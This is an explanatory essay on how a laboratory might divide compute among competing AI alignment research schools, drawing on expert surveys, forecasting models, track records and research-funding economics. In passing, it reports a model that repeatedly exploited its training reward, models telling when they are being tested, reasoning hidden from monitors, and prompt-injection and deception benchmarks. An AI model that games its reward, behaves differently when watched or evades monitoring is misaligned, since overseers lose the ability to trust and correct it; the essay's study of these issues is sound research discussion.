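None of these measures is enough on its own to decide how to divide the 100 units. Fresh ratings by members are good evidence that a school is achieving its own goals, and a shared test can compare two schools that both accept it beforehand. To choose between schools that accept no common test, the budget holder needs to estimate whether each agenda can work.

### Why prospects are hard to judge

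An agenda's prospect is the chance that it works at all. No school's reward model measures this, because the raters judge ideas from within the school's assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are poor judges of it too. They class steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise "fuzzy task", because it involves deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

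Physics recovered because experiments eventually exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and that alignment cannot rely on it at all. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. This argument is stronger for safety assessments than for budgets. A laboratory that backs the wrong school for three months has wasted some compute and can still change its mind, but it will do so only if a later result reveals the mistake. For the schools that are hardest to test, there may be no such result.

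Many successful papers from one school are weaker evidence than they look, because they tend to share assumptions. Suppose a school has published ten encouraging results, each with a 30% chance of being misleading. The probability that all ten are misleading is about 6 in a million if those chances are independent, but 30% if all ten results rest on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false. AI agents can increase the number of such papers from ten to a thousand without making the assumption any more likely to be true.

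### Surveys of research priorities

One way to estimate prospects is to ask experts. For *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 research areas, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only areas they knew, scoring from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each. The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. The institute multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both statements.

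| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| Embedded agency (a topic in agent foundations) | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (a branch of interpretability) | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |
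| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 69 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |

The method in the last row fits most naturally with iterative alignment, which has the most workers of any school. The favoured school may therefore depend on whether one counts staff or asks experts.

The ranks are very imprecise. If the four people who rated control typically differed from the average by about one point, the standard error of its promise score would be about 2.9. A range of one standard error on either side of that score covers 4th to 34th place. An average can also hide a split between raters. The seven importance ratings for feature and circuit analysis had a variance of 2.95, among the highest in the survey. Two 5s, three 4s and two 1s would produce the published mean and variance, though nobody would have given a 3, the rating closest to the mean of 3.43.

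A more basic limitation is that neither statement measures an agenda's chance of success. Importance is rated on the assumption that the core challenges have been solved, and tractability concerns measurable advances within two years. An agenda could therefore score well on both and still have almost no chance of aligning a very capable model. One that needs ten years would score badly on tractability even if it were certain to succeed, and the institute acknowledges that its definitions may put long-term work at a disadvantage. Many of the respondents it recruited had written key papers in the areas surveyed, and because the answers were anonymous, the institute could not check whether people favoured their own field.

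A laboratory that runs its own survey should ask for the probability that an agenda will achieve a stated result by a stated date, and report members' and outsiders' answers separately.

### Models that forecast research results

Language models can predict some experimental results better than experts can. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and tested whether models could predict which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Without further training, GPT-4.1 did about as well as guessing. After the team trained it on 6,000 older pairs and let it search the literature, it predicted 77% of 1,585 newer pairs correctly.

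The team also had 25 language processing researchers vote on 45 pairs, five per pair. The majority picked the better idea in 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system in 29 (64.4%). The sample is small, but it gives little reason to trust expert intuition about which method will win. On a set of 35 unpublished ideas, the system got 63.6% right. Its accuracy also held up when the team added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which eases the worry that a forecaster will favour the more prestigious school.

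However, both ideas in each pair came from the same paper, because differences in set-up make results from separate papers hard to compare. The team also left out papers without experimental comparisons, including those aimed at "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. This filter would probably have excluded much of interpretability and nearly all of agent foundations.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, went further by comparing ideas from different papers that had reported scores on the same benchmark. Their small trained model picked the better-scoring idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The ideas in the main test came from the same years as the training ideas, so the test was not strictly a forecast. The team also tried to train a model that explained its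 predictions. With reinforcement learning alone, the model consistently exploited the reward and produced incomplete reasoning, even though every prediction had a known right answer. Training on worked examples before reinforcement learning fixed this, but the version that gave reasons was less accurate, at 71.35%.

Past results can also help agents choose what to try next. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings. Giving a language model knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting improved the rank correlation between its predictions and the results of untried changes by 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. When agents used these predictions to choose experiments, their best gain was 15.8% larger, or 11.6% larger if the knowledge came from other settings. So a school's log of its experiments, including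 the failures, is worth keeping and may be worth sharing with its rivals.

All three systems need a common score. They could help school A choose experiments, or compare A with B on a test that both accept, but without one they cannot compare either school with C. Bowkis and colleagues identify a further limit, which is that training agents to predict the results of honesty tests is only as good as the tests. Even if an agent predicted the results of deception benchmarks perfectly, that would not show whether the benchmarks detect deception in a very capable model.

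### Track records

A school's past success rate is useful only if we know roughly how often good researchers fail. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven alignment failures, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method and could not revise it after seeing results. For three of the seven alignment failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's general abilities, so a few unsuccessful attempts in a row are normal.

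Uncertainty about success rates matters most for small schools. Suppose school A has succeeded in 10 of 50 projects and school C in none of 5. At the usual 95% level, A's results are compatible with a true success rate between about 10% and 34%, and C's with any rate up to about 45%. C's record is therefore too short to show that it is worse than A.

The criteria for success have to be set before the results are known, or each school will count whatever it achieved as success. An agent like Chen and colleagues' writes a short paper before each experiment, and a school could add a prediction to that paper. Even then, the record would measure success only on projects that the school chose for itself. An agenda could also produce forty good experiments on today's models and still fail on later models.

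### How quickly the favourite changed in interpretability

Expert opinion about an agenda can also change within months. Many interpretability researchers believed that a single neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, mixes unrelated concepts and is therefore hard to interpret directly. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature would stand for one concept. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its approach as finding features and then tracing the circuits through which they interact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* called interpretability one of the "highest-risk, highest-reward investments" in its portfolio. At the time, people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words.

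In a 2025 post listed by Arb Research, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave them a lower priority. That December, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up its ambition of reverse-engineering models and would work directly on specific safety problems, measuring its progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

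In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and described a new variant. Researchers were also developing other tools. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), also in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

Lindsey (3 December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted away from seeking a complete account of how models work, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that the team increasingly needed interpretability to investigate why current models had misbehaved. Another was that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their internals more urgent.

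In 21 months, two leading teams changed their main goal, and one of them also turned away from sparse autoencoders. Only some of this is evidence about interpretability's prospects. Google DeepMind's negative results are evidence about one tool. The growing need for monitoring makes interpretability more valuable but does not change the odds of fully understanding a model. The two teams' decisions to stop pursuing full understanding do not prove that it is impossible.

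Before any of these changes, raters in *Expert Survey* scored applied interpretability far above feature and circuit analysis. Both teams later moved in the same direction, but with six to eight raters per area, the match could be luck. Either way, a laboratory should keep separate, dated estimates for an agenda and for its current tools.

### Recording a prospect as a range

With evidence this weak, a single probability would be false precision. A range is more honest, provided that everyone knows what it refers to. The laboratory first writes down what would count as success and by when. It then asks for two estimates: the chance that the school's main assumptions are true, and the chance that its methods work if they are. The school's members and some outsiders both answer, and the laboratory keeps the lowest and highest answers that someone can defend with reasons. Multiplying the two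 low ends and the two high ends gives the range. With invented figures:

| School | Assumptions are true | Methods work if so | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2–0.9 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.06–0.54 |
| B | 0.5–0.8 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.10–0.32 |
| C | 0.1–0.5 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.01–0.20 |

A has the highest upper end but a lower end below B's, because so much depends on whether its assumption about deception is true. A would rank first by midpoint, at 0.30 to B's 0.21, but the answers give no reason to think the midpoint is more likely than any other value. Some decision rules need only the two ends. The ranges also extend beyond any one person's estimate if different people doubt A's assumptions and its methods. Multiplying each person's two answers first, then keeping the lowest and highest products, avoids this.

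Each entry needs a date and the names of the people who supplied the two ends of its range. It should list the assumptions that the school shares with others, so that the laboratory does not treat two bets on the same assumption as independent. It should also state which results would move each end. For example, if an experiment showed that models can deceive people without practice, the highest defensible estimate for A's assumptions might drop from 0.9 to 0.4. A's upper end would then fall from 0.54 to 0.24, below B's.

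## Splitting compute when chances of success can be estimated

If the budget holder can narrow each school's range to a single probability that people are willing to defend, they can calculate how to divide the 100 units of compute. The simplest version of this calculation gives all 100 units to one school.

### Why the favourite might get everything

If each unit of compute given to a school produces as much progress as the one before, it is best to give all the compute to the school that makes the most progress per unit. Suppose a unit produces 5 points of progress in school A, 2 in B and 1 in C. Giving A all 100 units would produce 500 points, while a 60/25/15 split would produce 365. The same holds when the figures are uncertain, if 5, 2 and 1 are averages over the possible outcomes and the budget holder wants the highest average total. Each unit moved from A to B still loses 3 points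 on average.

The argument suits a small funder best. Someone who adds one unit of compute to a field that uses thousands will hardly change what the next unit can achieve. A laboratory that supplies much of a school's compute will reduce what the next unit can achieve, because the school's later ideas tend to repeat its earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues set agents to work on reducing flattery, 98% of the methods the agents proposed trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Researchers probably learn less from the hundredth method of that kind than from the tenth.

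Navascués and Budroni (2018), in *Theoretical research without projects*, give a more general reason to expect diminishing returns. Suppose a group does badly on a medium budget and very well on a large one. With the medium budget, it could save its money, work at full scale for half the time and do nothing for the other half, which would improve its results. They admit this has limits, since a thousand postdocs hired for one day would achieve little. AARs can start and stop more easily than postdocs, so the argument fits them better.

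Returns on compute also diminish when a solution from any one of the three agendas would be enough, since a second solution from school A would add nothing. School A also can't succeed if its main assumption is false, so if that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, no amount of compute can raise A's chance of success above 50%.

Concentration fails more completely when agendas need each other's results. Compute for A is then wasted unless B gets some too.

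### Equal marginal returns

With diminishing returns, the best split is one where the last unit of compute given to each funded school adds the same amount, and the first unit given to any unfunded school would add less. If school A's last unit adds 1 point and school B's next unit would add 2, moving one unit from A to B gains a point. The budget holder can keep moving units until no move helps.

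This marginal return is easy to confuse with the average. A school that has produced 300 points from 60 units averages 5 per unit, but its sixtieth unit may have added almost nothing. Navascués and Budroni show that equalising average returns still achieves at least half of the best possible total if returns diminish and the schools' outputs can be added up. They also tested the method on six Austrian researchers, using publication counts, a measure they call terrible. Splitting the money equally achieved 81% of the best total, and equalising average returns achieved 95%. Which researcher should get the most money depended on the size of the budget.

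### The running example

Call an agenda viable if enough compute would eventually make it succeed. School i's agenda is viable with probability q, and if it is, x units of compute solve the problem with probability 1 − exp(−x/s). The school's chance of success is therefore

P = q × (1 − exp(−x/s))

The constant s sets how quickly returns flatten. A viable agenda has an even chance of success after 0.69 × s units, which is 21 units if s is 30 and 139 if s is 200. Let q be 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. All three figures fall within the ranges recorded earlier, though A's is near the top of its range. If the agendas are independent and one success is enough, the laboratory's overall chance is

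1 − (1 − P of A) × (1 − P of B) × (1 − P of C)

| Units for A/B/C | Chance of success, s = 30 | Chance of success, s = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 48.2% | **19.7%** |
| 60/25/15 | 51.6% | 15.6% |
| 69/28/3 | **52.1%** | 16.9% |
| 33/33/33 | 46.3% | 11.9% |

The best split in each column is in bold. When s is 30, spreading the compute helps a little, but an equal split is worse than giving it all to A. When s is 200, every unit taken from A lowers the total.

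Equal marginal returns lead to a formula simple enough to use by hand:

units for a school = K + s × ln(q / (1 − q))

K is whatever makes the shares add up to 100, and any school with a negative result gets nothing. The formula puts A ahead of B by 1.39 × s units and ahead of C by 2.20 × s. When s is 30, the first 42 units go to A, A and B share the next 49 equally, and C gets nothing until the budget passes 90. When s is 200, B would get nothing until A had 277 units.

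If A used 42 units without success, the chance that its agenda is viable would fall from 50% to 20%, which is B's starting figure. When one success is enough, the next unit matters only if the earlier ones have failed, so 20% is the right figure to compare with B's.

At that point A has reached three quarters of its maximum chance of success. With 100 units of compute, A reaches that point only if s is below about 72. If s is higher, the laboratory should give B nothing. The decision therefore depends at least as much on how far the favourite's returns have flattened as on how promising the minority schools are.

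Needing only one success also favours A. If each success added value regardless of the others, the best split at s = 30 would be 59/31/10. But a success in B adds nothing when A also succeeds, and A succeeds often. C's 3 units barely matter, since giving them to A and B would lower the overall chance of success by only about 0.04 points.

Compared with backing A alone, the 60/25/15 split gains 3.4 points if s is 30 and loses 4.1 if s is 200. If a budget holder thinks the two values are equally likely, A alone averages 33.9% and the split averages 33.6%. Better information about s would therefore be more useful than further argument about the shares.

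Setting the estimate for A to 0.3, the middle of its recorded range, also changes the result. With s at 30, the best split becomes 52/36/12 and beats backing A alone by 8.4 points instead of 3.9.

The best split also depends on how much compute other laboratories give each school. Suppose they are about to put 60 units into school A, and a success is equally valuable wherever it happens. The best split of the laboratory's own 100 units is then 29 for A, 48 for B and 23 for C. Other laboratories usually back a favoured school too, so a laboratory that considers only its own compute will tend to give that school too much.

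### Estimating how far returns have flattened

A laboratory can measure how returns flatten with more compute more easily with AARs than with people, because it can run the same agenda several times on different budgets. Wen and colleagues suggest giving agents the question of how well a research direction would turn out with a given number of GPU hours.

The basic tool is a progress curve, which plots the best score so far against the compute used. If returns follow the model above, each further unit closes the same fraction of the gap to a perfect score, so two points on the curve are enough to estimate s:

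s = extra compute / ln(earlier gap / later gap)

If 50% of the gap is left after 20 units and 36% after 30, s is about 30. Wen and colleagues' agents started from a human baseline of 0.23 and reached 0.97 in 800 AAR-hours. The gap shrank from 0.77 to 0.03, so s was roughly 250 AAR-hours, or a quarter of a unit. Another 800 AAR-hours could have gained at most 0.03.

But that s describes only one benchmark. The team later tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. An agenda that has nearly finished its benchmark may still have made little progress toward its real goal.

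Luck can also produce a curve that looks like steady progress with diminishing returns, because the best of many noisy scores keeps rising as more are added, though more and more slowly, even if all the methods are equally good. Each point on the curve should therefore be a score from rerunning the leading method, and the laboratory needs several independent runs at each budget.

If a team's progress levels off as it uses more compute, that may mean only that its training method has reached its limit. Chen and colleagues restricted one team working on flattery to ordinary supervised training but let it use any data. The team tried more methods than any other and closed only 4.5% of the gap. Another team, which could also train the model to stay close to a reference copy's output probabilities, closed 18.7%. Agents with no restrictions closed 26.4%. A budget holder who saw only the restricted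 team's progress would have concluded that more compute was useless, when the team needed permission to try other training methods. These were single runs on one small model, so the exact figures could change.

The test may also stop being informative while the agenda still has room to progress. Chen and colleagues took methods from different ranks on two leaderboards and tested them with Petri, their separate audit. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the untrained model scored 8.7, with lower scores being safer. The median method scored 2.5 and the top method 2.1, so nearly all the improvement had come by the middle of the leaderboard. Scores for deception followed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations: there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may be close to their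 limit, or returns may be logarithmic and still rising.

These explanations lead to different budgets. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of compute adds the same amount, so each extra unit of compute adds less, but the gains never stop. If a doubling adds 5 points in A, 2 in B and 1 in C, and the points can be summed, the best split is proportional to those values, about 62/25/13. The laboratory needs results from budgets that differ by a factor of eight or more to tell a logarithmic curve from one that levels off.

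Navascués and Budroni estimate a recipient's marginal return by dividing the change in output between its last two funding rounds by the change in funding. If the funding barely changed, a small fluctuation in output produces an enormous estimate. They therefore replace negative estimates with zero and cap the rest at the recipient's average return. A laboratory could use the same limits for schools whose shares of compute change little from quarter to quarter.

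School C may have no score to plot. The best substitute is to ask its members, and some outsiders, how much compute would give the agenda a 50% chance of success if its assumptions are right. Dividing the answer by 0.69 gives s. Their estimates may well be poor, but leaving them out means assuming a value for s without saying so.

### What economists worked out about parallel research

In the model, the laboratory commits all 100 units at once. Economists have studied when to run approaches in parallel and when to try them in turn, beginning with work on military aircraft. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of a programme that aims for a large advance, when nobody knows which design is best.

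*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks the example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. An air force wants a new fighter. Building a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design needs $100 million and 50 months.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
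|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the air force from developing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is best. Scherer adds the last row, which Nelson left out. Building one prototype at a time and dropping poor designs is the cheapest plan and the slowest. Parallel work therefore mainly saves time, and Scherer finds that it is more worthwhile when success is valuable and each approach is unlikely to work.

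In Nelson's example, even a poor design eventually flies, and a prototype reliably shows whether a design is good or poor. An alignment agenda may never work, and a pilot may not reveal whether it will. But pilots use little compute. One as large as Wen and colleagues' project would use 0.8 units, so all three schools could run one for a total of 2.4. Pilots make sense for A and B if the results could change the budget holder's mind, but a pilot for C may reveal very little.

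If the laboratory does try agendas in turn, it need not start with the most promising one. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) considers a company that will use only one of two new technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one year and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At 10% interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet starting with omega is worth 56.3, slightly more than the 55.9 from starting with alpha, because the company doesn't have to pay for alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if omega fails.

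Weitzman's rule gives each option a reservation price, the guaranteed payoff that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and trying the option. Omega's is about 58 and alpha's about 56. The searcher tries the option with the highest reservation price first and stops once the best result so far exceeds every remaining reservation price. When all successes are worth the same, the searcher starts with the option that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

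Suppose a decisive test of C's agenda takes 5 units of compute and has a 0.1 probability of success, while a test of A's takes 50 units and has a 0.5 probability. C should be tested first because its chance of success per unit is 2%, compared with 1% for A. If testing stops after a success, starting with C uses 50 units on average and starting with A uses 52.5, with the same overall chance of success. It can therefore make sense to test a minority school's agenda early without giving that school a large share of the compute.

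Weitzman assumes that payoffs are independent, that only the best result counts, and that the searcher can try any number of options but must finish each one before starting the next. If the number of tries is limited, the rule can fail. For example, if the company could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. The rule therefore gives an order for tests but cannot by itself divide a fixed budget.

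The choice of projects also matters. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two research teams that each choose a project, where society benefits only from the better result. Similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, while unusual projects cost more. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that "parallelism need not imply waste", unless a single large project gains more from its scale than diversity would add. They also prove that, under their assumptions, competing teams choose projects that are too similar. When a team chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival is more likely to succeed if the team fails. Society benefits from this, but the team ignores it because it profits only from winning.

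Suppose the laboratory already has a project in A with a 50% chance of success. Another A project with a 40% chance adds nothing to the overall chance of success if it can work only when the first one does. An independent project in B with a 20% chance adds 10 percentage points. The budget holder benefits whichever school succeeds, and so has a reason to fund the B project. A's members don't share that reason, and A's reward model doesn't reflect it. Most of Dasgupta and Maskin's results assume risk neutrality, so this case for variety doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

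### When agendas need each other

The cases so far involve agendas that are substitutes, meaning that a success in one makes the others less valuable. Other agendas are complements, which are worth more together. For example, a training method from school A might be safe to use only if school B can detect the models on which it failed. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether B's next result would be worth more or less if A succeeded first.

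If success requires both A and B, the laboratory's chance of success is the product of their chances. With s at 30 for both schools, giving A all the compute yields zero, an 80/20 split yields 4.5%, and a 50/50 split yields 6.6%, the highest possible. The best split depends only on how quickly each school progresses. A's higher chance of being viable doesn't affect it, because q multiplies the result by the same amount however the laboratory divides the compute. If B's s were 60 and A's stayed at 30, the best split would be about 43 for A and 57 for B, so the slower school would get more.

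In the extreme case, the result depends only on the weakest part, and compute for any other part is wasted until the weakest catches up. The combined score that Chen and colleagues gave their agents has a milder form of this problem, because it is a geometric mean, which falls sharply if any one benchmark lags. With ordinary supervised training, the best method for flattery closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark and 1.1% on another, and its combined score was 4.5%. More progress on the first benchmark would have raised that score very little.

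Schools can also complement each other by sharing knowledge. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading one another's results, the team closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. This was a single run. All five agents also worked on the same problem, so schools with different aims might gain less from sharing. Scherer notes that the case for running projects in parallel is stronger when they can learn from each other as they go, but that there is reason to run a project first if its finished results would help later ones. If C's definitions would improve A's experiments, C should get its compute early, even if its own agenda is unlikely to succeed.

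When one school depends on another, a third school's share can also change. Suppose A cannot succeed without B, but C can succeed alone. The chance that A and B are both viable is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, the same as C's, and A and B have to divide their compute between them. With s at 30, the best split gives C about 45 units, compared with 3 when the three schools were substitutes, and gives A and B about 27 or 28 each.

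## Funding rare, large successes

The calculations so far counted every success as equally valuable. If a few successes are worth far more than all the others, it may be best to use compute on projects that will probably fail. Hits-based funding accepts many failures in the expectation that a few large successes will supply most of the value. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has argued for this approach since 2016.

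### Why accept a 90% chance of failure

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, a funder that wants the highest expected value is indifferent between them.

Risk is therefore not an advantage in itself, but Coefficient Giving has several reasons to expect risky grants to do well. Some of philanthropy's largest successes, including the research behind the contraceptive pill, began as unpopular bets. Philanthropists can back ideas that governments and companies would struggle to justify to voters or shareholders. Venture capital firms make most of their money from a few investments. And someone else has probably already funded any idea with strong evidence and wide appeal. This last reason applies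 best to alignment, where a small school like C gets little compute from anyone. The reason about philanthropists' freedom is weaker for a company's laboratory, which has shareholders.

Coefficient Giving also distrusts consensus, because compromise between many people tends to produce decisions that are reasonable but seldom outstanding. Its senior leaders therefore often defer to the staff who know a cause best. In automated research, a reward model trained on everyone's ratings likewise tends to favor work that is reasonable but seldom outstanding.

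A policy like this needs many projects. Wen and colleagues' project would use about 0.8 of the 100 units, so the budget could fund 125 projects of that size. If each has an independent 1% chance of a very large success, the chance of at least one is 72%. But suppose all 125 depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 2% chance of success if it is. The expected number of successes is still 1.25, but the chance of at least one falls to 46%. Spreading the projects across schools with different assumptions therefore reduces the risk that none succeeds.

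### Average ratings and the upper tail

Suppose ten people rate four projects from 1 to 5. Seven belong to school A, two to B and one to C.

| Project | A's ratings | B's ratings | C's rating | Average | Average of top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined training method | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Replication | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Vague proposal | 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
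| Long shot | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 2 | 1.9 | 5.0 |

If the laboratory can fund two projects, ranking by the average rating selects the refined method and the replication, while ranking by the upper tail, here the two highest ratings, selects the long shot and the vague proposal. A reward model that predicts the average rating will score the long shot lowest of the four, even though two people think it could be decisive.

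A five-point scale cannot represent very large differences in value. Averaging is still sound, since expected value is an average. Suppose that ratings of 1 to 5 correspond to values of 0, 1, 3, 10 and 100, and that each rater is equally likely to be right. The long shot then has an average value of 20.1 and the refined method 8.6. The long shot stays ahead as long as a 5 is worth more than about 43, or just over four times as much as a 4. The laboratory should therefore ask raters separately how valuable a project would be if it worked and how likely it is to work, because a single rating mixes the two.

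With per-school models, the long shot can be funded without any special rule. B's model gives it a 5 and the refined method a 3, so B can run it with B's own compute, whatever A's members think. But this works only because both supporters belong to B. If two of A's members had given the long shot a 5 and the other five had given it a 1, its average within A would be 2.1, and A's model would reject it. A large school therefore needs to check for high ratings among its own members. It could use Barreto and colleagues' shared features to train a model that predicts each member's rating separately, and then count the predicted 5s.

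Adding up scores for separate criteria can also eliminate a long shot. Gu and colleagues summed their AI raters' seven scores, which covered feasibility, plausibility and expected effectiveness as well as significance and excitement. An idea that scored 100 each for significance and excitement but 20 on each of the other five criteria would get 300 points, fewer than the 420 for an idea that scored 60 on all seven.

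Some investors use a voting rule that avoids this. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) found that a substantial share of prominent US venture capital firms will make an early investment if a single partner champions it. *Catching outliers*, a later version of the work, reports that the firms do this to avoid missing exceptional companies. In its model, each partner sees a different side of a project, and the best projects are outstanding in some respects even if they are flawed in others. The argument for a single champion depends on a few projects being worth far more than the rest.

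### How reviewers score novel proposals

An experiment in medical research gives some support to the worry that reviewers mark down unusual work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers at a medical school each score 15 of 150 short proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who wrote them. They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a database of 21 million articles. The predicted score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel. Most of this penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the least novel, a little more novelty raised the score.

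That estimate depends heavily on adjustments for the topic, the author's record and how the proposal was written. Without them, the penalty was only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues can't rule out that the most novel ideas really were worse.

Reviewers in the same experiment were harsher on work close to their own field, perhaps because they noticed more flaws. The nearest reviewers scored work about a point lower than the most distant ones. If alignment researchers behave similarly, B's members could rate B's ideas lower than A's members rate A's, even if the ideas are equally good. This is another reason to compare ratings only within a school.

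Discussion may make reviewers more cautious. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues recruited 369 reviewers, showed most of them invented scores attributed to other experts, and let them revise their own. Reviewers who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. The difference was much smaller, 0.63 against 0.56, among reviewers whose first score was near the middle of the scale, where the invented scores could be either higher or lower. But discussion also helped Baig and colleagues' raters discover that they had misread proposals. A sensible compromise is to record each rating before discussion and let raters change it afterwards only if they can name a factual mistake.

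Scientists seem to want funders to give some weight to disagreement among reviewers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks proposals by their average score and funds them in order until the money runs out. For *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked 313 NIH-funded scientists to rank real project summaries paired with invented review scores. On a nine-point scale, the scientists would accept an average 0.1 points lower if the variance of the scores was 1 higher. They valued disagreement most in projects close to their own research, and applying the preferences they showed there would reverse about 10% of funding decisions.

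This preference is mild. It closes only about a quarter of the gap between the long shot and the refined method if the ratings in the table are stretched to nine points. When Carson and colleagues told a separate group of scientists to drop a project because the budget had shrunk, the scientists tended to drop projects that reviewers disagreed about.

There is also evidence against using disagreement at all. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, followed 227 funded biomedical projects. Projects with better average scores later received more citations, but those that had divided their reviewers did not. But the funder had chosen the 227 from 2,063 applications by average score, so a proposal with one enthusiast and many critics would rarely have been among them. Disagreement in this sample mostly meant that one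 reviewer disliked a project that the others liked. The study is therefore good evidence against rewarding variance in general, but little evidence about projects like the long shot.

Reviewers do not always disagree because they hold rival outlooks. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another had mostly small effects on how far they agreed. A laboratory should therefore count strong supporters and ask for their reasons, but give no credit for a wide spread of scores.

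Overriding the average may do little harm for proposals near the cut-off. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a study of 130,000 NIH grants found that better scores predicted more citations and patents, but a reanalysis found that almost all of this predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, a range that includes the usual cut-off, scores predicted these outcomes barely better than chance. This argument is weaker for the long shot than for the vague proposal, because the long shot is far below any such cut-off.

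### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence that tolerating failure benefits research comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US research charity. It funds scientists instead of projects, usually for at least two five-year terms, and encourages them to take risks. A typical NIH grant covers a defined project for three to five years, and a scientist who has no results by the end may lose the funding.

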